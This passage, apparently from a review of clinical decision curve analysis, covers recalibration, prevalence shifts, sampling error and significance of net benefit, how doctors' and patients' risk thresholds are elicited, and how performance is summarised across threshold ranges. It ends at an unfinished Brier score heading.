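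Millard and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients, 20% of them with the disease, and found that recalibration could substantially improve their example model at thresholds between 10% and 60%. To close such a gap, an analyst can convert old scores into new risks by fitting a smooth logistic curve (Platt scaling) or a rising step function (isotonic regression). The envelope is somewhat optimistic because the best cut-off is chosen in the same data used to measure net benefit, so in a small sample part of the gap will be luck. Recalibrating the model on some patients and testing it on others gives a fairer estimate.

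The simplest correction moves every patient's log odds by the same amount. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model for predicting medium-to-giant coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease* (2026) applied it to a model trained on data that deliberately over-represented rare cases. The model had predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred, and the correction brought the predicted total close to the actual number. The corrected model beat both default policies at thresholds from 1% to 28%, although it still overestimated the highest risks. Class weighting, which makes errors on one class count more during training, can distort predicted risks in a similar way to over-representing rare cases.

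### Moving a model to a hospital with a different prevalence

Recalibration normally requires outcomes from patients in the new hospital. If prevalence is the only thing that differs, the new prevalence is enough, and the correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let P₀ be the prevalence in the first hospital and s₀ the risk that an accurate model gives a patient there. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the patient's features are among people with the disease than among people without it. Then

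s₀/(1 − s₀) = P₀/(1 − P₀) × L.

Now assume that sick patients in the second hospital have the same mix of features as sick patients in the first, and that the same is true of healthy patients. L is then unchanged, and the equation also holds for the new prevalence P₁ and the new risk s₁. Dividing the second equation by the first removes L:

s₁/(1 − s₁) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × [P₁/(1 − P₁)] / [P₀/(1 − P₀)].

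If the accurate model from the invented example moves from a hospital with a prevalence of 10% to one with 4%, the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.375. The three risks drop from 3%, 9% and 26% to 1.1%, 3.6% and 11.6%. An analyst can also estimate the new decision curve without data from new patients by combining the sensitivity and specificity at each cut-off with the new prevalence.

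| Policy | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 16.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the first hospital | 0.0611 | 0.0224 |
| Uncorrected model in the second hospital | 0.0065 | −0.0108 |
| Corrected model in the second hospital | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Treat all in the second hospital | −0.0105 | −0.1520 |

At a threshold of 16.7%, doctors would do better to ignore the uncorrected model. The corrected model neither helps nor harms at that threshold, because none of the three groups has a high enough corrected risk. At 5%, the correction nearly doubles the net benefit, which is still far below that of the first hospital, partly because there are fewer cases to find.

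Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area*, object that a decision curve covers a range of thresholds but only one prevalence. They calculate the range of prevalences in which a test beats both default policies. At a cost ratio of r, and ignoring any harm from the test itself, a cut-off with a true positive rate TPR and a false positive rate FPR is useful between

FPR / (FPR + r × TPR) and (1 − FPR) / [(1 − FPR) + r × (1 − TPR)].

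In the example, the cut-off that flags only the highest-risk group has a TPR of 52% and an FPR of 16.4%. At a cost ratio of 5, it is useful where the prevalence is between 5.9% and 25.8%, so the second hospital's prevalence is just outside the range. Liu and colleagues score a model by adding up the widths of these ranges over all cut-offs. In one diabetes dataset, the model with the best score ranked only 23rd by AUC. However, the score weights every prevalence in a range equally, including those that no clinic will see. The range for a single cut-off is easier to use, because a hospital can check whether its prevalence lies inside it.

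### Averaging over a range of prevalences

A developer may not know exactly where a model will be used. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper, keeps the cost ratio fixed and averages performance over a range of prevalences. The evaluator sets the limits of the range, for instance by asking clinicians. At each prevalence in the range, the method corrects the scores with the formula above, reweights the sick and healthy patients to match that prevalence, and calculates net benefit.

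The average weights prevalence uniformly on the log-odds scale, because prevalence can differ tenfold or more between populations. If the limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, about half of the weight goes to prevalences below 1 in 1,000. Flores and colleagues define net benefit by adding credit for true negatives, whereas the usual formula subtracts a penalty for false positives. At a given prevalence and cost ratio, this raises every model's net benefit by the same amount, so the differences between models stay the same.

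The evaluator does not have to repeat the calculation at hundreds of prevalences. As prevalence rises, so does each patient's corrected risk, and there is one prevalence, π*, at which it reaches the threshold. For the highest-risk group in the example, that happens at 5.9% for someone with a threshold of 16.7%. If a patient has the disease, the model misses it at every prevalence from the lower limit a up to π*. If the patient is healthy, the model flags them unnecessarily from π* up to the upper limit b. Summing the weighted errors over the log odds of prevalence gives

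- ln[(1 − a)/(1 − π*)] for a patient with the disease, and
- ln(b/π*) × t/(1 − t) for a patient without it.

When π* lies outside the limits, the method uses the nearer limit. Apart from this clipping, the result is a version of the log score, a standard penalty in machine learning. The ordinary log score also averages over prevalences, but over a range so wide that the score is not very informative about clinical use.

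Flores and colleagues tried the method on the public part of eICU, a database of intensive care patients, where a severity score called APACHE IV predicts death in hospital. Accuracy and AUC were higher for Black patients than for white patients, but the higher accuracy came entirely from the difference in death rates. When the researchers compared the two groups at the same prevalences, the model did worse for Black patients. Its predictions separated survivors from non-survivors better in this group but were badly miscalibrated.

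This example illustrates the method well but is weak evidence about the model. Only about 10% of patients died and about 10% were Black, so the confidence intervals were too wide to support any conclusion. In the full database, performance in the two groups was much more similar. The example also used accuracy, so it did not test the part of the method that handles unequal costs.

This approach assumes that sick patients look alike everywhere, and that healthy patients do too. The assumption is most plausible in diagnosis, where the disease causes the features that the model uses, but it can fail even there if, for example, a specialist hospital sees more advanced tumours that are easier to detect. It is less plausible for predictions of future events. A town with more smokers will have more heart disease, but the risk for a smoker of a given age may be the same as anywhere else. The original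 scores would then still be right, and correcting them for prevalence would make them wrong. Flores and colleagues recognise that such predictions need different methods, but their own test case doesn't fit the assumption well, because severe illness is a cause of death in hospital rather than a result of it.

Outcomes from the new hospital can show whether the assumption holds. If only prevalence changes, every patient's log odds shift by the same amount, leaving the AUC and calibration slope unchanged. In the testicular cancer study, the share of patients with benign tissue fell from 52% in Norway to 27% in Indiana, but the AUC also fell and the slope was only 0.53, so correcting for prevalence would not have been enough. The model was probably overfitted to its 150 Norwegian patients, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

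### Sampling error

A second sample of patients from the same hospital would give a somewhat different curve. Analysts usually estimate this variation with the bootstrap. From a test set of 1,000 patients, they draw 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the curve. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results at each threshold form a confidence interval. In *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* (2026), for example, the recalibrated model's decision curve has a shaded bootstrap band, and a dashed line shows the original model.

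At a single threshold, a formula gives nearly the same answer. Each true positive contributes 1 to net benefit, each false positive contributes −w, where w is the odds at the threshold, and everyone else contributes 0. The standard error is therefore the square root of

[TP/n + w² × FP/n − NB²] / n.

In the previous section's example of two models tested on 1,000 patients, model A had a net benefit of 0.0742 at a threshold of 5%. The formula gives a 95% interval of 0.056 to 0.092. Model A's advantage over treat all was 0.0216, with a much narrower interval of 0.015 to 0.028. This interval is narrower because both policies treat the flagged patients, so chance variation among them cancels out. Vickers and colleagues warned in 2023 against comparing the lower edge of a model's confidence band with the treat-all line, because the two curves rise and fall together from sample to sample.

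The difference in net benefit between a model and treat all depends only on the patients below the threshold, who may be very few. Suppose a model leaves 40 of 600 patients unflagged at a threshold of 5%. If one of them has the disease, the model's net benefit is 0.0018 higher than that of treat all. If three do, it is lower by the same amount. At high thresholds, the problem is having too few flagged patients. *From Stage to Systems* (2026), a study of bladder cancer models, reports unstable decision curves in the range where the models classed few patients as high risk. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example from a large trial of heart attack treatment, where a simple model flags nobody at thresholds above about 23%. Its curve then stays at zero, and the graph alone does not show that the model has stopped distinguishing between patients. Hoessly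 recommends showing the distribution of predicted risks and a bootstrap band alongside the curve.

A comparison of two models depends only on the patients whom one model flags and the other does not. These patients tend to be near the threshold, so the result can depend on a few people even when the test set is large.

### Whether net benefit should be statistically significant

Vickers and colleagues calculated how many patients a study would need to show a statistically significant benefit. They imagined testing a prostate cancer model on 600 men, a quarter of whom had high-grade cancer. The model was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUC of 0.76. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying every man. The difference is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men, but its 95% interval extended just below zero, to −0.0004.

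| Threshold | Men needed to compare the model with treat all | Men needed to compare two models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,400 to 3,000 | 10,000 to 12,000 |
| 7.5% | about 12,000 | about 50,000 |
| 5% | more than 250,000 | many millions |

The last column assumes that the difference between two models is half as large as the difference between a model and treat all. Few researchers could recruit samples this large. Vickers and colleagues conclude that requiring statistical significance would keep useful models out of clinics. They also object to the requirement in principle, because a scientist who fails to reject a hypothesis can wait for more data, but a doctor with a patient in the room has to choose. They compare the doctor to someone who must take one of two buses to catch a train. One bus has arrived in time on 70% of past trips and the other on 67%. The passenger should take the first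 bus even though the difference is far from significant.

In a 2019 editorial cited by Vickers and colleagues, Kerr and two co-authors argued that policy-makers need some measure of uncertainty, particularly where the current policy is to treat no one. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody has published a convincing case in which a confidence interval improved the decision about whether to use a model. They accept that an interval can show a need for more research. If it includes a substantial loss compared with treat all or treat none, they would use the model for now but collect more validation data.

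Their argument is sound for a choice between options that are equally easy to adopt. It is weaker when one option is new software that a hospital must buy, install and monitor. The basic formula for net benefit leaves out those costs, so a hospital could reasonably ask for a margin that covers them. The estimated net benefit may also be too high if researchers tried many models and reported the best one. Vickers and colleagues partly allow for this. They want good statistical evidence for a model before anyone draws its decision curve, and they note that a model built on random noise can produce a favourable curve. Their point about urgency applies less to regulators, who can ask a manufacturer for more data before approving a device.

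Instead of a significance test, they suggest calculating the probability that a model is the best option. For example, in a test on 1,000 patients, the previous section's model B had a net benefit 0.0044 higher than model A's at a threshold of 5%. If model B flags everyone model A flags, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.0009 to 0.0096, and the p-value is about 0.10. A study would need about 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Yet if the evaluator had no reason to favour either model beforehand, the same data imply a probability of about 95% that model B is better, so it is the better choice for anyone who has to choose now.

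Value-of-information analysis addresses the separate question of whether to run the larger study. The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from knowing for certain which option is best, compared with choosing the one that looks best on current evidence. For models A and B it is about 0.00006 per patient, or roughly six extra cases found per 100,000 patients. That would hardly justify a study for a rare disease, but it might justify one for a national screening programme. A related measure, the expected value of sample information, estimates the gain from a validation study of a particular size.

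These methods are still uncommon in research on prediction models. Vickers and colleagues note that the value of information varies by threshold, and that researchers have not settled how to interpret a range of such values.

Data from a single hospital also cannot capture differences between hospitals, however many patients are included. With data from several hospitals, researchers can use a Bayesian meta-analysis to estimate the probability that a model would be the best option in a new, randomly chosen hospital. According to Vickers and colleagues, this probability can be close to 1 at many thresholds even when the intervals around the decision curves are wide and overlap.

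## Which risk thresholds clinicians and patients hold

The range of thresholds for a decision curve has to come from people who weigh a missed case against an unnecessary intervention, because it cannot be derived from the data used to draw the curve. Researchers have estimated thresholds by questioning doctors, showing them hypothetical patients, inferring them from prescriptions, and surveying patients. These methods can produce very different thresholds for the same decision.

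### Asking doctors

The simplest way to find a doctor's risk threshold is to ask how many patients the doctor would biopsy, at most, to find one cancer. An answer of ten means a threshold of 10%. In the 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues, the urologist who gives that answer also justifies a range of 5% to 20% for high-grade prostate cancer. The urologist supports the lower limit by noting that about 5% of 70-year-old men have such a cancer, yet doctors don't biopsy nearly every 70-year-old, and that a man's risk of cancer should be higher than his 4% risk of an infection from the biopsy. The upper limit is 20% because the urologist cannot imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk were higher than that.

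The comparison with infections assumes that an infection is as bad as a delayed cancer diagnosis. By the same reasoning, someone who thought the delay was five times as bad would accept a biopsy at a risk of 0.8%, if discomfort and cost are left out. The urologist's upper limit of 20% is also open to dispute. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* uses thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30% to evaluate a prostate model that combines PSA with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The paper suggests higher thresholds for men who particularly want to avoid a biopsy or who have other serious illnesses.

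Doctors can easily misunderstand the question, which is about the lowest-risk patient worth a biopsy, and answer for the average patient they biopsy instead. If a quarter of the men a urologist biopsies have high-grade cancer, the urologist averages four biopsies per cancer. The urologist might then answer "four", which implies a threshold of 25%, despite routinely biopsying men with a 10% risk.

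Another method derives the threshold from regret. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, a physician rates two regrets from 0 to 100, one for failing to give necessary treatment and one for giving unnecessary treatment. Dividing the first rating by the second gives the cost ratio. The paper's two hypothetical physicians rate the failure to treat at 50 and 70. If both rated an unnecessary biopsy at 10, their cost ratios would be 5 and 7, and their thresholds 16.7% and 12.5%. The threshold is sensitive to the smaller rating. If the first physician rated the unnecessary biopsy at 5 instead of 10, the threshold would drop to 9.1%. A physician's regret may also include fear of blame, which is not a harm to the patient.

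Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, asked 214 doctors at Cleveland Clinic hospitals two questions. Hospital patients can develop blood clots in their veins, and preventive heparin injections reduce that risk but cause some bleeding. Guidelines recommend the injections for high-risk patients without specifying what probability counts as high.

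When the doctors were asked what probability of a clot they would consider high, their median answer was 5%. The scale ran from 0% to 10%, so some may have chosen 5% because it was the midpoint. The median for the largest number of patients they would treat to prevent one clot was 50. Heparin prevents about 46% of clots, so a doctor who would treat at most N patients to prevent one has an implied threshold of 1/(0.46 × N). For N = 50, that is 4.3%, although the paper reports 5.4%.

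The individual answers to the second question ranged from 1 to 1,000, even after the researchers removed two extreme ones. An answer of 1,000 implies a threshold of 0.2%, while an answer of 1 implies a threshold above 100%, which would rule out heparin even for a patient certain to develop a clot. Some of these doctors had presumably misread the question.

### Working backwards from decisions

In a vignette study, doctors read about invented patients with known risks and say whether they would treat each one. The threshold is the risk at which a doctor switches from no to yes, or at which half of a group would treat. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, derive thresholds from doctors' treatment recommendations without asking them to estimate a risk, because doctors are poor at estimating probabilities.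 They were particularly interested in raised eye pressure. Doctors reading a vignette have to weigh a specific case, but an invented patient cannot refuse treatment or return with side effects, so they may give the textbook answer.

Electronic health records show what doctors did with real patients. Patel, Steinberg and colleagues studied prescriptions of cholesterol-lowering statins in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior* (2021). Their main dataset covered 4,705 adults who had a cholesterol test at Stanford Medicine between 2009 and 2013 and had neither diabetes nor a history of cardiovascular disease. Within 180 days, 1,045 of them (22.2%) received a prescription.

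The researchers calculated each patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with the pooled cohort equations, a US risk calculator published in 2013. They then fitted a curve for the probability that a patient with a given risk received a statin:

P(statin) = logistic(b₁ × log(risk) + b₂).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and b₁ and b₂ are constants estimated from the data. A version without the logarithm fitted slightly worse. The curve can be inverted to find the risk at which doctors prescribed with a given probability, and Patel and colleagues reported two such points.

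| Point on the curve | Before 2013 | After 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of patients receive a statin | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Patients receive a statin at the cohort's overall rate | 3.6% | 3.9% |

Patel and colleagues interpret the first row as the risk at which doctors are indifferent. They acknowledge that the second row has no such meaning in decision theory, though it may be a useful reference. The later figures come from 23,291 patients tested after the equations appeared. These figures suggest that doctors barely changed their behaviour, perhaps because few used the new calculator. The method works whether or not doctors used the calculator, since it needs only a calculated risk and a record of what the doctor did.

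The two points from before 2013 determine the rest of the curve, which is quite flat. About 11% of patients with a 1% risk would receive a statin, 32% of those with a 7.5% risk and 36% of those with a 10% risk. The curve would show how doctors' thresholds were distributed if every doctor had a firm threshold and always followed it. But even at a risk of 100%, the extended curve leaves about 27% of patients without a statin, and hardly anyone could hold a threshold that high. Some patients must have gone untreated for other reasons, such as refusing the drug or having a doctor who relied on cholesterol levels. The 23% figure is therefore weak evidence of how doctors weigh a heart attack against a statin's side effects.

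It also depends on the calculator's accuracy. Patel and colleagues checked that the equations ranked their patients about as well as they had ranked the original ones, which tests discrimination but not calibration. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) found that a US cohort of 6,098 people had only 50% to 64% as many heart attacks and strokes as the equations predicted. If the same was true at Stanford, a calculated risk of 23% was really between 12% and 15%.

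Patel and colleagues conclude that doctors' behaviour broadly agreed with the later guideline, whose cut-offs were 5%, 7.5% and 20%. This conclusion is generous, because the two learned thresholds are so far apart that most plausible cut-offs lie near one or between them. The researchers are more cautious about using a learned threshold as an operating point, because it could make existing mistakes or biases permanent. They mainly suggest that hospitals compare a proposed cut-off with it, or use it to check whether doctors treat groups of patients differently at the same risk.

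Mittman and colleagues used the same approach for blood clots and compared the result with several other ways of setting a threshold. They used records of 47,889 patients admitted between 2017 and 2020. The table also shows how many clots and major bleeds they would expect if doctors followed each threshold and never gave heparin to patients at high risk of bleeding.

| Basis for the threshold | Threshold | Patients at or above it | Clots per 1,000 | Major bleeds per 1,000 |
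|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' survey answers | 5.4% | 3.4% | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| Cut-off of an established points score | 1.5% | 19.3% | 10.8 | 5.5 |
| Doctors' recorded behaviour | 1.25% | 26.2% | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1.0% | 30.2% | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35.2% | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Health benefit, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% | 8.5 | 6.6 |

Doctors said they would give heparin at a 5% risk of a clot, but they behaved as if the threshold were 1.25%. Their stated threshold implies a cost ratio of 19, meaning that a clot is 19 times as bad as unnecessary heparin, while their behaviour implies a ratio of 79. Hospitals' decades of encouraging preventive treatment may explain some of the difference. The 1.25% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data, because 61% of patients received heparin although only 26% had a predicted risk above 1.25%. If the chance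 of receiving heparin rose smoothly with predicted risk and reached 50% at 1.25%, fewer than 61% of patients would have received it.

Doctors' recorded decisions reflect their mistakes as well as their values. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared emergency doctors' decisions to test for heart attacks with an algorithm's predictions of the results. Doctors often ordered tests that the algorithm predicted would have low value. A doctor who tests a patient with a 1% risk might have a very low threshold or might believe the risk is 10%, and the record would be the same in both cases. *The threshold model revisited* notes that doctors often act above or below the threshold that expected utility prescribes, depending on the context.

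### Cut-offs in guidelines

Guideline panels also disagree, even though they review the evidence more thoroughly than a busy doctor can. Tamoxifen lowers the risk of breast cancer but has serious side effects, so doctors offer it only to women whose risk is high enough. Flores and colleagues list three cut-offs for that risk: a historical standard of 1.66%, a frequently cited 2%, and the 3% that the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends. These correspond to cost ratios of about 59, 49 and 32. A woman with a 2.5% risk should consider the drug under the first two cut-offs but not the third.

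The current US cholesterol guideline, the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026), replaced the 2018 version. To arrive at a risk threshold, the panel compared the number of people who must take a statin for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke with the number who must take it before it causes one case of diabetes (Guideline Central, *Dyslipidemia 2026*, 2026).

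A moderate-intensity statin cuts the risk of a heart attack or stroke by 35% and causes diabetes in one person in 100. For someone with a ten-year risk p, benefit and harm are equal when

0.35 × p = 0.01, and so p = 2.9%.

The panel rounded this to 3% and made it the threshold for considering treatment. For a high-intensity statin, which cuts the risk by 45% but causes diabetes in one in 33 people, Guideline Central gives a break-even point of about 7%.

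This calculation counts a case of diabetes as exactly as bad as a heart attack or stroke and includes no other harm. Someone who thinks a heart attack is three times as bad as diabetes would get a threshold of about 1%. Someone who minds taking a pill every day for ten years as much as an extra 1% chance of a heart attack would get 5.7%. The panel notes that people who develop diabetes on a statin almost always had raised blood sugar beforehand, which is a reason to give the diabetes less weight. The panel's 3% threshold is clear and reproducible, but it depends on a value judgement that many patients would not share.

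Comparing cut-offs from different guidelines can be misleading if the risk calculator has changed. According to Murphy and colleagues, doctors recommend statins from a ten-year risk of 7.5% under the older guideline and from 5% under the new one. The new cut-off is slightly stricter despite the lower number, because the new calculator, PREVENT, generally gives risks 40% to 50% lower, so an old 7.5% corresponds to roughly 4% on the new scale. In their cohort, the share of people recommended a statin fell from 55.2% to 50.4%.

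However, the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that 41% of US adults without cardiovascular disease who take no cholesterol-lowering drugs now qualify for statin consideration, up from 26%. This count includes everyone who may consider a statin, and the guideline now lets people aged 30 to 59 do so because of their 30-year risk. About 16 million people in that age group have a 30-year risk of at least 10% but a ten-year risk below 3%. The period over which risk is estimated can therefore matter as much as the threshold.

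Other analyses of statins reach different figures. Patel and colleagues cite a cost-effectiveness study that suggested a threshold of 3% to 4%, and another evaluation in which thresholds near 20% did better than lower ones, especially for older patients. *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular events in people with HIV* puts the average threshold at 13.8% over ten years. The disagreement is partly factual, since these studies cover different patients and assume different drug effects. Sabouret, Mafrica and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, point out that PREVENT may need local recalibration before other health systems adopt the US thresholds. Even with recalibrated risks, those thresholds would still reflect an American value judgement.

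### Asking patients

Wynants and colleagues observe that physicians' judgements tend to differ from patients' views, and that patients' views ultimately matter more. Researchers can ask a patient for a threshold directly. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, which implies a cost ratio of 4. To give a useful answer, he needs to understand what a 20% risk means, what a biopsy involves and how much an early diagnosis would help.

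Health economists use two indirect methods to measure how good a state of health is, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. In a standard gamble, people choose between living in an impaired state and taking a treatment that either cures them or kills them. If they are indifferent when the chance of a cure is 90%, the state has a value of 0.9. In a time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in the impaired state, such as ten years. An answer of nine years also gives 0.9.

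Calculating a threshold requires four of these values. The harm H is the value of being healthy without a biopsy minus the value of being healthy after an unnecessary one. The benefit B is the value of having a cancer found minus the value of having it missed. If a man rates the first pair at 1 and 0.995 and the second at 0.90 and 0.85, H is 0.005, B is 0.05 and the threshold is 9.1%. If he rates being healthy after an unnecessary biopsy at 0.990 instead, the threshold is 16.7%. In a time trade-off over ten years, those two ratings correspond to giving up 18 days and 37 days to avoid the biopsy, and few people could answer so precisely. Attitudes to gambling and to the distant future also affect the answers.

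A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments that differ in features such as effectiveness, side effects and cost. A statistical model then estimates how much weight they give each feature. If the features include missed cases and unnecessary interventions, the ratio of those two weights is the cost ratio. The result depends on which features the researchers include, and an average can hide groups with opposite preferences.

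Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Patient versus physician preferences for lipid‐lowering drug therapy*, ran such an experiment with patients and physicians in China. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, while physicians cared most about lowering LDL cholesterol. Patients also gave more weight than physicians to taking the drug by mouth and taking it less often. Preferences varied within each group too. These results cannot be converted into a threshold, because lowering cholesterol is a way to prevent heart attacks, not an outcome patients experience. But they suggest that patients might weigh a treatment's side effects and inconvenience more heavily than their doctors do, which would give patients higher thresholds.

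Patients' refusals are harder to interpret. Xie, Martin and Turchin (2025), in *Reasons for non-acceptance of statin therapy by patients at high cardiovascular risk*, reviewed the medical records of randomly selected patients who had turned down a statin. The most common reason, recorded for 51.5%, was a preference for changing their lifestyle. This doesn't necessarily mean that their thresholds were above their own high risk, because someone who expects diet and exercise to work just as well may be as worried about a heart attack as anyone else. Their refusal reflects a belief about the alternatives, which better information might change.

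Neither study measured the risk at which patients would accept a statin, so they cannot show how widely patients' thresholds vary or how far they differ from doctors'. *Exploring Patient Views and Acceptance of Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the protocol for a study of men with suspected prostate cancer, notes that nobody knew whether such men would accept the trade-offs of skipping a biopsy after a clear scan. It also describes an inconsistency among doctors, many of whom consider it excessive for MRI to miss 10% to 20% of significant cancers even though the traditional biopsy misses about half. A study that gave patients and doctors the same description of a decision and asked both for a threshold would be more useful than another survey of doctors alone.

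### Whose thresholds should set the range

The case for testing a model over a range of thresholds is that people's values differ in ways that more data about the model would not settle. Flores and colleagues give the example of men who all value survival but disagree about how bad it would be to live with the side effects of prostate treatment.

Some of the observed variation in thresholds comes from error. The gap between 5% and 1.25% in the Cleveland hospitals probably reflects poorly understood questions and established routines more than differences in values. An evaluator who included every stated or implied threshold would get a range so wide that hardly any model could pass.

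Patients have the strongest claim to set the range, because they live with the results of a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors know more about what each outcome involves, and they can correct a patient who thinks a biopsy is major surgery. Vickers and colleagues argue that patients don't need to be directly involved in setting the range for a study, because a range already allows for differences in their preferences. Their urologist does consider patients who dislike medical procedures. But doctors' ideas of what patients want may be wrong, as the Chinese experiment suggests. Asking even a few dozen patients would test whether the limits of the range are right.

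Researchers should correct poorly informed answers about risk thresholds before using them. *Patient acceptability and preferences for communication of coronary artery calcification findings*, a British interview study, found that many participants overestimated or underestimated their own risk of cardiovascular disease and knew little about statins. Some relied on a doctor they trusted, and one called statins "a con". Researchers can explain the risks in plain numbers, check that people have understood, and then ask for a threshold. If someone still gives an unusual answer, they should treat it as a genuine preference.

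Leaving very extreme thresholds out of the range does little harm, because a model is of little use to the people who hold them. A man who wants a biopsy at any risk above 1% should have one without consulting the model if it never predicts a risk that low. Someone who would refuse a biopsy at any risk the model can predict doesn't need the model either. The evaluator can exclude both patients' thresholds as long as doctors still respect their choices. It is a separate question how to weight the thresholds inside the range, for example by how many patients hold each one.

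One argument for a single public threshold is also that two patients with the same risk get the same offer, whichever doctor they see. A screening programme has to decide whom to invite. A health service that pays for treatment has to consider what else the money could buy, and individual patients have no special authority over how much it should spend. Mittman and colleagues' cost-effectiveness threshold of 1.0%, for instance, assumes a spending limit of $100,000 per year of healthy life. Without that limit, the same analysis gives a threshold of 0.3% and favours heparin for every eligible patient.

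A public standard is more persuasive for deciding which treatments to offer than for deciding who should accept them, since patients can decline. A health service could offer biopsies from a risk of 5% and leave a man with a risk of 8% to decide for himself. The model would then still have to work at the thresholds of the men who are deciding. Standards also change, as the cholesterol and tamoxifen cut-offs have, and hospitals may keep using a model after the threshold it was tested at has been replaced. Even Mittman and colleagues, who want a more uniform approach, recommend that guidelines give a range, because the right threshold varies with resources and patients' preferences.

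### Fixing the range before seeing the results

Researchers who choose the threshold range after drawing the decision curve can choose the part where their model looks best. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, for example, defines the reasonable interval of thresholds as the one between the points where the model's curve crosses the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. This is circular, because a model that is useful at any threshold will look good over a range chosen this way.

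Basing the range on prevalence avoids that problem but can lead to strange values. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* uses a range of 47.5% to 87.5%, which is the observed prevalence of 67.5% plus or minus 20 percentage points. At the top of that range, an unnecessary follow-up counts as seven times as bad as a missed case, which few people would accept for a screening test. Copying the range from an earlier paper is safer if that paper justified it. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* takes its upper limit of 35% from the original study, which at least prevents the researchers from adjusting it to suit their results.

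A better procedure starts by specifying the patients, the intervention, the alternative and the number of years over which the model predicts risk. Researchers can then ask doctors and patients for a range of thresholds, from the risk at which almost nobody would want the intervention to the risk at which almost nobody would refuse it. Vickers and colleagues point out that this is easier than finding one correct threshold, since it requires only a general idea of what is reasonable. They add in their 2019 guide that if nobody has even a general idea, the model cannot inform a decision and there is no point in drawing a decision curve.

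The researchers should next compare the answers with guideline cut-offs and recorded practice, and investigate any large discrepancy. They should write the limits and the reasons for them into the study protocol before anyone calculates net benefit on the test data. The published graph can show a wider range, but the conclusions should depend on the protocol's limits. Cabitza and colleagues also want articles to state a model's trade-offs and how these influenced its development and the choice of threshold.

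This procedure is hard to apply to preventing blood clots. Mittman and colleagues propose a range of 0.9% to 1.5%, which covers four of their six thresholds. But two of those four, the Youden index and the cut-off of the points score, depend on how well a score separates patients and involve no judgement about clots and bleeding. The only other support for such a narrow range is a cost-effectiveness model and a doubtful estimate of doctors' behaviour. They reject doctors' survey answers of about 5% because they think hospitals would be unlikely to accept so little preventive treatment, but the doctors might have good reasons for their answer. Until someone asks doctors again with a clearer question, and asks patients too, a range of 1% to 5% would be easier to defend. It covers cost ratios from 99 to 19, and a model with the highest net benefit throughout would be a good choice whichever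 figure turns out to be right.

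## Combining performance over a range of thresholds into one number

When two decision curves cross within the agreed range, neither model is better at every threshold. Of the two invented models tested on 1,000 patients, for example, model B is better at a threshold of 5% and model A is better at 20%. A hospital that can run both could use model B for patients with the lower threshold and model A for patients with the higher one. If it can run only one, it has to weigh a gain at 5% against a loss at 20%. Developers face the same problem when they want a single score to rank many versions of a model.

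### Areas under the decision curve

An obvious summary is the area under the decision curve within the range, which is the average net benefit multiplied by the range's width. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a 2026 study of screening for opioid misuse, uses this measure and plots decision curves from 5% to 50%. If the area covers the same range as the plots, thresholds above 20% get two-thirds of the weight, and at those thresholds a missed case counts as less than four times as bad as an unnecessary intervention.

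Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, object that the plain area treats all thresholds in the range as equally common. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* adds that a single doctor may have only one threshold, and that doctors as a group prefer the middle of the range to its ends. Talluri and Shete therefore weight each threshold by f(t), its frequency among patients:

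weighted area = ∫ f(t) × NB(t) dt.

If patients hold only two thresholds, this is the net benefit at each one multiplied by the share of patients who hold it.

Few datasets record thresholds, so Talluri and Shete estimate the distribution of thresholds from each patient's predicted risk and the doctor's decision. If a patient with a predicted risk of 12% had the intervention, their threshold must have been 12% or less, and otherwise it must have been higher. The method first assumes that all thresholds are equally common. It then calculates how likely each threshold is for each patient, adds up the results to get a better distribution, and repeats these steps until the distribution stops changing.

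In simulations of prostate cancer surgery, the method recovered the true distribution after 100 rounds. The weighted area also had more statistical power than a comparison at individual thresholds. When two models differed least, it identified the better one in 53% of simulated datasets, compared with 31% for individual thresholds. The simulated doctors always intervened when the risk reached the threshold, but real doctors make mistakes and their patients sometimes refuse. With records like those of statin prescriptions at Stanford, the method would treat refusals and errors as very high thresholds.

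### The Brier score as an average of regret

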